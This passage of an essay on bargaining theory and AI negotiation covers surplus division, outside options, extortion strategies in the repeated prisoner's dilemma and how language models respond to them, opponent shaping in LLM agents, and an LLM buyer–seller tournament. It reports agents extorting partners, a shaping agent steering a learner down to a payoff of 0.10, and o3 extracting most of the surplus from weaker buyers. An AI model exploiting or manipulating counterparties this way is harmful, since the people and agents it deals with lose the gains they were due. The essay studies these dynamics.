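If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.95 and player 2 has one of 0.80, player 1 gets 0.20/0.24, or about 83%. Player 2 accepts the remaining 17% at once. If it refused, it could get about 21% in the next round, but at its discount factor that is worth only 17% now. If player 1, the more patient player, is the seller in the price negotiation, the price is 93.33, and the buyer gains 6.67 out of 40.

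Moving first accounts for little of this. If the impatient player makes the first proposal, the patient one still gets 79%. Both figures approach 81% as the time between offers shrinks, if each player's impatience per day stays the same. Two equally patient players get nearly equal shares. The formula then reduces to 1/(1 + δ), which gives the first proposer about 51% when δ is 0.95.

In this model, the players agree immediately and waste none of the surplus, but they divide it very unequally. Osborne notes that this is the only equilibrium in which the players' threats are credible. That result assumes that there are only two players and that each knows the other's discount factor. With three or more players, when all must accept a proposal, every possible division can be agreed immediately in some equilibrium. The formula also does not describe how actual negotiators behave, and experiments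 are needed to find out whether language models follow it when a prompt tells them how patient to be.

### When an alternative improves the terms

Whether a negotiator's alternative to a deal changes the division depends on how it enters the bargaining. It might be what the negotiator receives if the talks collapse for a reason outside anyone's control, such as a deadline or a lost connection. Or it might be an *outside option*, which the negotiator can leave the talks to take at any time.

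Osborne shows that when two equally patient parties bargain under a small risk of collapse, each gets roughly what it would receive if the talks collapsed, plus half of the remaining surplus. A party that would do better in a collapse therefore gets better terms. An outside option, by contrast, affects the terms only if it is worth more than the party would have got without it, because a threat to leave for something worse isn't credible. If it is worth more, the other side has to match it but need not add anything.

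The table applies both results to a buyer who could get a similar item elsewhere.

| Buyer's gain elsewhere | Price if the buyer gets this only when talks collapse | Price if the buyer can leave at will |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 75 | 80 |
| 26 | 67 | 74 |

An outside option can matter more to a party in a weak position. The impatient buyer who would otherwise pay 93.33 gains only 6.67 from the deal, so an alternative worth 10 is a credible threat and lowers the price to 90. The same alternative would not change the price for a buyer who would otherwise pay 80, because that buyer already gains 20.

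Economists had often used outside options as the disagreement point in the Nash formula. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared that method with the prediction that outside options are irrelevant unless a bargainer would actually leave, and the second prediction performed well. However, Osborne points out that there are many equilibria again if the rules also let a party walk away just after the other has rejected its offer.

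An alternative is often another negotiation, so its value depends on how that negotiation would go. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. In each round the seller picks one buyer to bargain with, and chance decides whether the seller or that buyer proposes a price. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, 100 to the first buyer and 60 to the second. The usual prediction for patient players is that the seller trades with the first buyer at 60, the larger of half the first buyer's value (50) and the second buyer's full value (60).

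That prediction holds if nobody's behaviour depends on what happened in earlier rounds. Abreu and Manea show that any price from 50 to 100 is possible once behaviour can depend on earlier rounds. Prices fall below 60 when the seller, after a failed round with one buyer, nearly always goes back to the same buyer, so the two hardly compete. Prices near 100 arise when the first buyer expects that rejecting a bad offer will send the seller into a long and fruitless negotiation with the second. The range is narrower if chance decides which buyer the seller meets. The price then can't fall below 55 in this example, and if the second buyer's value were less than 50, the price would be exactly 50.

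Abreu and Manea propose two restrictions that together restore the price of 60. One is that a failed round with the first buyer doesn't sharply increase that buyer's chances of trading relative to the other buyer's. The other is that the seller never approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail. Both assumptions about behaviour seem reasonable, but software need not satisfy them. A selling agent that keeps returning to whichever buyer it spoke to last could benefit little from having a second buyer.

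### When fair-minded agents disagree

Agents with a sense of fairness can avoid these problems by settling on a fair division if they have the same idea of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) examines what happens when they don't. The paper uses the term *normative disagreement* for a conflict between principles for choosing among deals that would benefit everyone.

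Their simplest example is a variant of a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither player can gain by defecting, so the only difficulty is which concert to attend.

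Three respectable principles recommend different choices. The utilitarian principle, which maximises the total payoff, favours Bach, with a total of 5. The egalitarian principle, which maximises the payoff of whoever gets less, favours Stravinsky. The Nash solution, which here maximises the product of the payoffs, favours choosing the concert by tossing a coin that both players can see. This gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. Principles like these can still rule out some deals. If one option instead gave players 1 and 2 payoffs of 15 and 10, and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial principle would recommend the second.

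The researchers trained pairs of small learning programs, not language models, by trial and error and then matched agents from different pairs. Some agents used a version of tit-for-tat, in which an agent follows a plan that is best according to a given principle and punishes a partner that seems to defect from that plan. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game, which each have a single obvious way to cooperate, agents that had never met usually cooperated. In games with several ways to cooperate, performance dropped a little when the agents shared a principle and a great deal when they didn't.

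One of these games takes place on a grid where two kinds of coin appear. Both players must step on one kind together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the other kind. The total payoff is highest if they always collect the shared coins, but these benefit one player more. Some agents maximised the total. Others also tried to limit inequality, which meant sometimes letting the less favoured player take a coin of its own. A third group accepted either principle and switched when the partner appeared to be following the other one. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the two principles.

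| First agent's principle | Partner maximises the total | Partner also counts inequality | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Also count inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accept either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two principles produced a score of 0.12 when assigned to the players one way and 0.92 when swapped, probably because the game favours one of the players. If the favoured player cares only about the total and the other cares about equality, each has a principle that suits itself, and they clash. If they swap, each is willing to concede what the other wants. In the first case, the agents can also mistake disagreement for bad faith. Stastny and colleagues found that tit-for-tat agents classified some of their partners' moves as defections and punished them, even though the partners were following an impartial principle.

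Flexibility solved most of this, but it lets a less flexible agent decide which principle both will play by. In the concert game, if player 1 insists on the utilitarian answer and player 2 will accept any reasonable principle, they will hear Bach every time. They coordinate perfectly, but player 1 gets 80% of the surplus. The score in the table wouldn't show this imbalance, because it counts an outcome as a full success if it satisfies either principle.

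Stastny and colleagues also prove that the trade-off applies beyond their particular agents. It arises whenever two agents follow different principles, each as part of an equilibrium, and the mismatch leaves both worse off than a deal they could have had. Neither agent can then get more than it would under the principle that suits it less. An agent designed to do better than that against many kinds of partner is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so some partner can exploit it. The experiments are more limited evidence, because the games were small and the agents knew one another's payoffs, which negotiators rarely do. Agents that can discuss their principles might also resolve disagreements that these programs could not.

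### Is the result simply the market outcome?

Someone might accept all this and still argue that the split is a market outcome, so it makes no sense to call it unfair. On this view, a patient seller with a strong position gets 83% for the same reason that a scarce good sells for a high price.

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the idea behind this objection a rigorous form in *No Need for Morality* (1982). Gauthier argues that in a perfectly competitive market, people who pursue only their own interests already reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, so moral constraints are unnecessary there. But the argument relies on competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a competitive market as one with many buyers and sellers, comparable goods and no gaps in information. If similar items are on sale everywhere for 80, no seller can get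 93.33 by being patient, because the buyer will go to another seller. Bargaining power affects the price only where competition leaves a range of possible prices.

Gauthier also thought that the outcome of a negotiation could be judged. Philosophers have used bargaining theory to look for fair divisions since Richard Braithwaite applied Nash's work to the problem in a 1954 lecture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*. Gauthier's later book *Morals by Agreement* is part of this tradition, and its rule for dividing gains gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when there are two parties.

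The objection also assumes that bargaining power determines a single outcome. In Abreu and Manea's model, the price ranges from 50 to 100 depending on what the parties expect of one another, even when the buyers' values and everyone's patience stay fixed. These expectations might come from habit or from the way a developer trained an agent. Calling a price that rests on them "the market price" does not seem to exempt it from criticism.

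A more practical defence concerns incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Locke's two reasons for letting a merchant charge more for corn near a famine. If the merchant sold cheaply, speculators would buy the corn and resell it at the higher price anyway. And merchants who could not profit in good markets could not cover their losses in bad ones, and would stop trading. These are good reasons to let prices respond to scarcity, but weaker reasons to charge one buyer more than everyone else because that buyer is desperate, which Locke thought unjust. Thomas Aquinas also seems to have equated the just price with the prevailing one, and he condemned sellers who used a temporary monopoly to charge more. *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, a recent defence of voluntary exchange, similarly rejects substantial inequality in bargaining strength, though it applies this test only to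 the exchange itself and not to the parties' general wealth.

An unequal split of the surplus is weak evidence of exploitation on its own. When a buyer pays 74 because another seller offers the item at 74, the buyer gets 65% of the surplus, but the seller has no complaint against the buyer because competition set the price. A buyer who pays 93.33 because it needs the item today and the seller can wait may have a complaint. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to know where the stronger party's bargaining power came from.

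## Extortion in repeated games

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain an unequal pattern of play through the threat of permanent defection, but only if both know the pattern and expect each other to follow it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose unequal terms alone, with a simple rule that the opponent need not understand or notice. They call this extortion, although the player makes no explicit threat.

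### How one player can fix the ratio of the gains

These rules are *memory-one strategies*, which depend only on the outcome of the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome. In tit-for-tat, for example, which copies the opponent's last move, every probability is 0 or 1. A longer memory gives the opponent no advantage, because Press and Dyson prove that a memory-one player scores the same against a long-memory opponent as it would against some opponent that also remembers only one round.

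Suppose the extortioner, X, aims to gain three times as much as its opponent, Y, where a player's gain is how much its payoff exceeds the payoff for mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection gives each player 1, so a player's gain in a round is its payoff minus 1.

| Previous round | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | X's chance of cooperating next |
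|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 (85%) |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 (50%) |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives X's probability of cooperating in the next round. X starts from 1 if it has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected, then adds the figure in the previous column divided by 26. After mutual cooperation (−4), the probability is 1 − 4/26 = 22/26. After a round in which only Y cooperated (+7), it is 0 + 7/26 = 7/26. Any divisor of 13 or more would enforce the same ratio.

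The rule works because X can't keep switching from defection to cooperation more often than it switches back. Over a long game the two kinds of switch balance, so the changes in X's probability must average zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof along these lines. Each change is the fourth column divided by 26, so the fourth column must average zero too. Whatever Y does, therefore:

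X's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (Y's average payoff − 1)

Press and Dyson call a strategy *zero-determinant* if it enforces a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. An *extortion strategy* makes X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff χ times Y's, where χ is greater than 1. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, where χ equals 1. Other zero-determinant strategies let X set Y's average payoff anywhere from 1 to 3, no matter how Y plays, but X cannot set its own payoff this way.

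### Why the opponent gives in

If Y refuses to cooperate, X soon stops cooperating as well, and each gets 1 a round. The only way for Y to average more than 1 is to let X gain three times as much. Y's payoff is highest if it cooperates in every round, and X's cooperation rate, x, must then satisfy

x = (22/26)x + (7/26)(1 − x)

This gives x = 7/11, or about 64%. X gets 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 3.73, while Y gets 3 and 0 in the same rounds, an average of 1.91. The pooled cooperation rate is 82%, and the two players realise 91% of the largest possible joint gain, but X takes 75% of the realised gain. Because only X defects, the payoff gap is the largest that a pooled rate of 82% allows.

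The same calculation for other values of χ shows how the terms vary when the opponent always cooperates.

| χ | Extortioner's cooperation rate | Pooled rate | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Efficiency | Split of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85% | 92% | 3.31 | 2.54 | 96% | 60/40 |
| 3 | 64% | 82% | 3.73 | 1.91 | 91% | 75/25 |
| 5 | 53% | 76% | 3.94 | 1.59 | 88% | 83/17 |
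| Without limit | 33% | 67% | 4.33 | 1.00 | 83% | 100/0 |

Harsh extortion is less likely to work, because an opponent whose payoff is barely above 1 has little reason to cooperate. Mild extortion is also the hardest to detect. A pair with a pooled cooperation rate of 92% and an efficiency of 96% would look fine on most benchmarks.

Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that adjusted its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its own score. Against an extortioner with χ = 5, the opponent ended up giving the extortioner the full 3.94 in all ten versions of the simulation they plotted. This opponent takes X's strategy as given. One that thinks X might change course can instead refuse to cooperate and accept low payoffs for a while in the hope of better terms. The game then resembles a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

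Refusal can succeed only if X responds to it. Press and Dyson imagine an extortioner who sets a strategy and then leaves. Y then loses money by resisting and changes nothing. A program running a fixed strategy unattended is much like this extortioner, so committing to extortion may be easier for software than for people.

### Generous strategies

A player can also tie the two payoffs together on terms that favour the opponent. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies *generous strategies*, which use the payoff for mutual cooperation as the reference point instead of the payoff for mutual defection. If mutual cooperation pays 3 and the factor is also 3, the generous player's shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff is three times the opponent's. For example, when the opponent averages 2.8, the generous player averages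 2.4.

As with extortion, an opponent that cares only about its own score should cooperate in every round, but now both players get 3 when it does. A generous player never earns more than its opponent, whereas an extortioner never earns less. If the opponent doesn't cooperate fully, the generous player loses more points than the opponent does.

### Extortioners among themselves

If two extortioners with χ = 3 meet, each one's gain must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so each player averages 1. The same happens when an extortioner meets tit-for-tat, which enforces equal gains. An evaluator who tested an extortioner only against copies of itself would see two agents that hardly ever cooperate, and would not learn how it treats a cooperative partner.

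This weakness matters in a population where successful strategies spread, because an extortioner that does well soon meets others like it. Hilbe and colleagues simulated players who tended to copy others with higher payoffs. Extortion persisted only in very small populations, of about ten players or fewer, where beating one's opponent matters more than earning a high payoff. In larger populations it was a temporary stage. Extortioners do no worse than constant defectors, so they could spread by chance among defectors, and more cooperative strategies could then replace them.

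Generous strategies did much better in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations. Except in very small populations, the players spent over a hundred times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance. But too much generosity is a disadvantage. In their simplified prisoner's dilemma, a generous strategy can resist every rival in a large population only if its shortfall is at most about twice the opponent's.

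The result changes if the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues mention buyers and sellers as an example, but they simulated host organisms and the symbionts that live inside them. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting quickly to their hosts. In the long run, the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus. To succeed, an extortioner has to keep its strategy even once its partner always cooperates. It could then earn more by always defecting (5 a round instead of 3.73), but the partner would have no reason to keep cooperating.

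Selling agents that developers seldom update might have a similar advantage over buying agents that learn from every deal. This is a conjecture from a simple model, but it goes against the natural assumption that the side that adapts faster gets better terms.

### How people respond

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested the theory on 60 students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The researchers did not tell the students that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. The table gives each program's probability of cooperating in the first round and after each outcome.

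| Program | First round | Both cooperated | Only the program cooperated | Only the student cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | 0% | 69% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | 0% | 86% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Mild generosity | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% | 15% |
| Strong generosity | 100% | 100% | 18% | 100% | 36% |

As the theory predicts, the extortionate programs earned more than the students, and the generous ones earned less. But the students did not give in to extortion as a player interested only in money would.

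| Students' behaviour | Against extortion | Against generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Cooperation rate, first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Cooperation rate, last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Share who always cooperated in the last ten rounds | under 14% | over 63% |

Generosity therefore paid more. The strongly extortionate program earned 19.2 cents a round and the strongly generous one 23.7. Judging by their total earnings, the students averaged about 13 cents against the extortionate program and 28 against the generous one. If mutual defection paid 10 cents and mutual cooperation 30, as seems likely from these figures, the strong extortioner did get roughly three-quarters of the joint gain. But the two players together got only about 30% of the available gain, compared with nearly 80% when the program was strongly generous.

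Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by about 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret students' refusals to cooperate as punishment. Slow learning could also explain some of the refusals, since the programs behaved unpredictably, but the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the students wrote afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

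However, people don't always resist extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* used longer games, and its subjects knew that they faced a computer. After a period of learning, they cooperated about as much with the extortionate strategy as with the generous one. The extortionate strategy earned more, and over half of the extortioners ended with more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's account, because there is little point in punishing a program that will never change its strategy.

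Resistance also depends on how much power each side has. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one treatment let a favoured player replace a partner, and 13 of the 29 favoured players became extortionate.

| Favoured player | Own cooperation rate | Partners' cooperation rate | Own payoff | Partners' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not extortionate | 51.9% | 51.9% | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
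| Extortionate | 37.1% | 59.2% | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |

The two cooperation rates average about 52% without extortion and 48% with it, a difference an evaluator could easily dismiss as noise. The gap in payoffs rises from zero without extortion to 11 cents with it.

Other experiments let people choose their own strategies. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that many tried to extort but succeeded only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. Rewards for winning can also make extortioners more stubborn. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players kept extorting despite their partners' resistance when the more successful player of a pair received a bonus.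 This is relevant to training AI agents because a reward for beating the other side works like that bonus.

### How language models respond

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) ran the same four programs against five small open-weight language models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. Two of the five were ordinary instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests. The other three were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

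The paper uses two metrics for these games. *Regime discrimination* is a model's cooperation rate against the generous programs minus its rate against the extortionate ones. The *conditional cooperation drop* is measured within a game, as the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which it cooperated and the program defected. High scores on both mean that the model cooperates more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and cooperates less after a partner takes advantage of it.

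| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The German students' cooperation rates give a regime discrimination of about +0.34, close to DeepSeek's. Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call the instruction-tuned models' reluctance to retaliate *passive compliance* and argue that it leaves them open to exploitation. It resembles repeatedly conceding in price talks whatever the other side does.

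The reasoning models tended to have the opposite problem. Against extortion, many of their games ended close to mutual defection. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often estimated how likely the program was to cooperate and then calculated the expected payoff of a single round. Defection always has the higher payoff in that calculation, which leaves out the effect of the model's own move on the program's next one. The extortionate programs also open with defection and never cooperate after mutual defection, so a model has to sacrifice a point before they will cooperate at all.

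The contrast between the two types of model is less clear than these labels suggest. Olmo, a reasoning model, discriminated less than Gemma, and five small models are too few to support a general claim. A score near zero can also mean that a model cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone.

Passive compliance may not have been a mistake in these games. The programs' strategies were fixed, so the best reply to extortion was to keep cooperating until nearly the end. Against strong extortion, a model that did this would average about 1.9 a round, while one that retaliated would get about 1. Refusal helps only against an opponent that might change its terms. The metrics therefore measure how closely a model resembles a person who resists unfairness, not how well it plays. Resistance could still help an agent that meets many partners, if those partners choose how hard to push based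 on how it usually responds.

Jung and colleagues also tested a reminder that maximising the payoff in one round may not give the highest total. It raised Qwen3-8B's regime discrimination from +0.53 to +0.80. The model kept cooperating with the generous programs, but its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed. The reminder made it behave more like the students, but did not lead it to the reply that would have earned the most against extortion. Llama's score barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. Only these two models were tested with the reminder, so its effect on reasoning models in general is unknown.

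They also put five copies of each model in a group, where every pair played ten rounds at a time. In some groups, they instructed two of the five to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. Compared with groups without such partners, the cooperation rate of the other three copies was 14 percentage points higher for Qwen3 and 12 higher for DeepSeek, but 12 lower for Llama and 9 lower for Gemma.

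### Agents that shape how others learn

An extortion strategy stays fixed while the opponent adapts to it. In *opponent shaping*, an agent learns how its own behaviour affects what its opponent learns, and uses this to steer the opponent toward behaviour that benefits the agent. The first well-known method, LOLA (2018), gave each agent an explicit model of how its opponent would update its strategy. Earlier learning agents had ended up defecting constantly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the LOLA researchers were surprised when their agents rediscovered tit-for-tat. A later method, M-FOS, shaped opponents without an explicit model of them.

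Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied this idea to language models. They trained pairs of agents, all based on the small model gemma-2-2b-it, on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. One agent, the *naive learner*, updated after every 20-round game to increase its own payoff, treating its opponent as fixed. The other, the *shaper*, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after every five games, with its total payoff across those games as the reward. Training could therefore favor a strategy that lowered the shaper's payoff at first but made the learner more cooperative in later games.

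Two naive learners ended up in mutual defection, with a payoff of 1.00 each. When a shaper faced a naive learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10, far less than the learner would have got from mutual defection. These payoffs imply that the learner almost always cooperated and the shaper almost never did. No extortion strategy could do as well as the shaper, because an opponent that replies sensibly to extortion gets at least 1, which limits the extortioner to about 3.67 in this version of the game.

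The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, then held its cooperation steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally withdrew the rest gradually. Learners more inclined to defect at the start needed encouragement for longer, but they too ended up with less than 0.1 per round. The extra information alone didn't explain the result. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a similar count of outcomes within each game, both still ended up defecting.

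The scores are for the agents at the end of training. A learner that kept training against a near-constant defector would presumably learn at some point to defect, which scores 1 instead of 0, so the exploitation may not be stable. The experiment also used only one small model, which could communicate only through its moves. It still shows that an opponent can exploit a language model through its training without any access to the model itself, which is a risk for agents that keep learning from their interactions with others.

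Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, where the best outcome requires both players to take a risk on each other, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each. With a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the researchers gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation, the naive learner's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. This made it an equilibrium for the shaper to cooperate while its opponent defected, so an agent that cares only about the total can be exploited.

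Two agents that can shape each other's behavior may do better than two fixed extortioners, who keep each other from gaining anything. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied shaping in small neural networks that were not language models. They first trained an agent against many random strategies, which taught it to identify its opponent and adapt within a single game of 100 rounds. They then froze that agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which was easy to steer because it adapted to its opponent. Large language models also adapt within a conversation, which could make them vulnerable in a similar way.

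When two of these trained extortioners played and learned together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of random strategies and other learners also reached high cooperation, and so nearly equal payoffs. This cooperation depended on the agents having to work out whom they faced. If the researchers revealed the opponent's identity or left out the random strategies, the agents ended up defecting against each other. With one of the two training methods, pairs of extortioners sometimes went back to defecting after beginning to cooperate.

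Developers can also train agents directly to resist exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a shaping method called Advantage Alignment to train language models that cooperate but are hard to exploit, including when the agents talk to each other and hold private information.

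## How one negotiator takes more of an agreed deal

An extortion strategy works because the players meet again and each move affects the next round. Two agents haggling over a single sale have no later sale to use as a threat, but they exchange several offers before they agree, and those offers determine where the price falls between their reservation prices. Experiments with language models have measured how the split varies with the opening offer, the pace of concessions, each side's patience and who moves first.

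### A tournament of buyers and sellers

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five language models bargain over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each agent knew its own reservation price but not the other side's, and both could look up the item's past high and low prices. The seller posted an asking price, the buyer responded, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. The agents could send messages, but an offer was binding only if they made it through a separate command. The researchers could therefore calculate each side's gain without interpreting the conversation.

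Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, making 15,000 negotiations. The table covers only the 400 listings where the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both.

| Model | Agreement rate as buyer | Surplus share as buyer | Agreement rate as seller | Surplus share as seller |
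|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 35.1% | 92.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 94.9% | 57.6% |

Agreement rates run from 86 to 98%, while surplus shares run from 24 to 77%. The most lopsided pairing was Gemini-2.5-Flash buying from o3. Flash kept 11.6% of the surplus, which would mean a price of about 95 in the negotiation between 60 and 100. The two reached a deal 91.5% of the time. As a buyer, Flash agreed with no other seller more often, so o3 would look like its best trading partner if judged by agreement rate alone. When Flash bought from DeepSeek, it closed only 83.3% of the deals but kept 36.5% of the surplus.

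Newer models have since replaced all five, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models compare. The instructions also told every agent to open aggressively and make smaller concessions over time. The differences therefore reflect how each model applied the same advice, and the models might bargain quite differently without it.

### Opening offers and concessions

In psychology, *anchoring* is the tendency of a first number to pull later numbers towards it. As a seller in the tournament, o3 opened at an average of 3.04 times its reservation price. The other four sellers opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs.

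After the opening offer, a negotiator's share of the deal depends on how fast it gives ground. Bergemann and colleagues measured a *concession rate*, the fraction of the gap between an agent's current offer and its own reservation price that it gives up in a round. Among the sellers, o3 had the highest rate, at 0.55, but it also opened much further above its reservation price. The table below applies each model's average opening and concession rate to a seller whose reservation price is 60. The prices are illustrative and do not come from the transcripts.

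| Seller | Opening price | After one concession | After two | Surplus share in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 182 | 115 | 85 | 77.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 124 | 96 | 81 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 124 | 91 | 75 | 57.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 128 | 91 | 74 | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 118 | 89 | 75 | 49.6% |

After two concessions, o3 was still asking the most, even though it had conceded the fastest. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached a similar price from an ordinary opening by conceding slowly (0.43). It opened at almost the same multiple as GPT-4.1 but took 15 percentage points more of the surplus. Its slow concessions seem to have lost it some deals, since its agreement rate as a seller was the lowest of the five. o3's was the highest, so a seller that took more did not necessarily close fewer deals.

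Buyers differed less in their openings, with first counter-offers 34 to 40% below the asking price. They varied more in how much of the gap between their offer and their limit they closed with each concession, from 0.47 for o3 to 0.67 for Flash. Suppose the seller asks 120 and the buyer's limit is 100. With their average figures, o3 would open at about 73 and Flash at about 76. After one concession, o3 would offer about 86 and Flash about 92, a price o3 would reach only with its second concession.

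As a buyer, Flash gave way quickly but still closed the fewest deals. It also negotiated for the fewest rounds, 5.7 on average, and walked away more often than the others. Gemini-2.5-Pro negotiated longest, at about seven rounds in either role. But the length of negotiation alone doesn't explain how much of a deal each model got, because DeepSeek as a buyer negotiated slightly longer than o3 and got much less.

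Flash also did worse when there was less to divide. It kept 17% of the surplus in the fifth of listings with the lowest buyer limits and 30% in the fifth with the highest. A couple of quick concessions use up most of a narrow price range. o3's share stayed between 44% and 50% throughout.

Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling as *price discrimination*, which means charging customers different amounts according to what each will pay. A seller that starts very high and comes down in steps finds out where each buyer stops resisting, and o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Flash and 67.7% from a copy of itself. This differs slightly from the textbook case because every pairing used the same listings, so Flash and o3 had the same reservation prices as buyers. Flash paid more because it resisted less, and a seller could not justify the higher prices by saying the goods were worth more to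 Flash.

The tournament shows which habits went with large shares, but not whether the habits caused those shares. The researchers did not change one habit at a time within a single model, and the five models differ in many other ways.

### The seller's advantage and the model's skill

Sellers took more than half of the surplus in most pairings, so o3's 77% as a seller partly reflects the role. Self-play helps to separate the effect of the role from negotiating skill. When a model bargains with a copy of itself, neither side is the better negotiator overall, so any uneven split must come from the roles and how the model plays them. In self-play, the seller's share was 51.5% for DeepSeek, 61.1% for GPT-4.1, 63.4% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 67.7% for o3 and 70.2% for Flash.

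DeepSeek's nearly even split suggests that the tournament's rules did not guarantee sellers a larger share. The size of the sellers' advantage depended on the model. Flash had the largest seller's share in self-play because it was such a weak buyer, so a large share there does not mean that a model sells well.

Another way to remove the effect of the role is to average a model's shares as buyer and as seller against the same opponent. Two equally good negotiators would each average 50%.

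| Model and opponent | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 against Gemini-2.5-Pro | 33.4% | 71.2% | 52% |
| o3 against GPT-4.1 | 55.5% | 80.4% | 68% |
| o3 against DeepSeek-V3 | 61.8% | 77.5% | 70% |
| o3 against Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.0% | 88.4% | 71% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro against Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.6% | 83.2% | 67% |

On this measure o3 was barely better than Gemini-2.5-Pro, and both were far ahead of the rest. These figures are averages over both roles, and o3 got a larger share when it sold than when it bought. When it bought from Gemini-2.5-Pro, it got only a third of the surplus.

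One thing the tournament can't separate is selling from speaking first, because the seller always named the first price.

### Patience and who moves first

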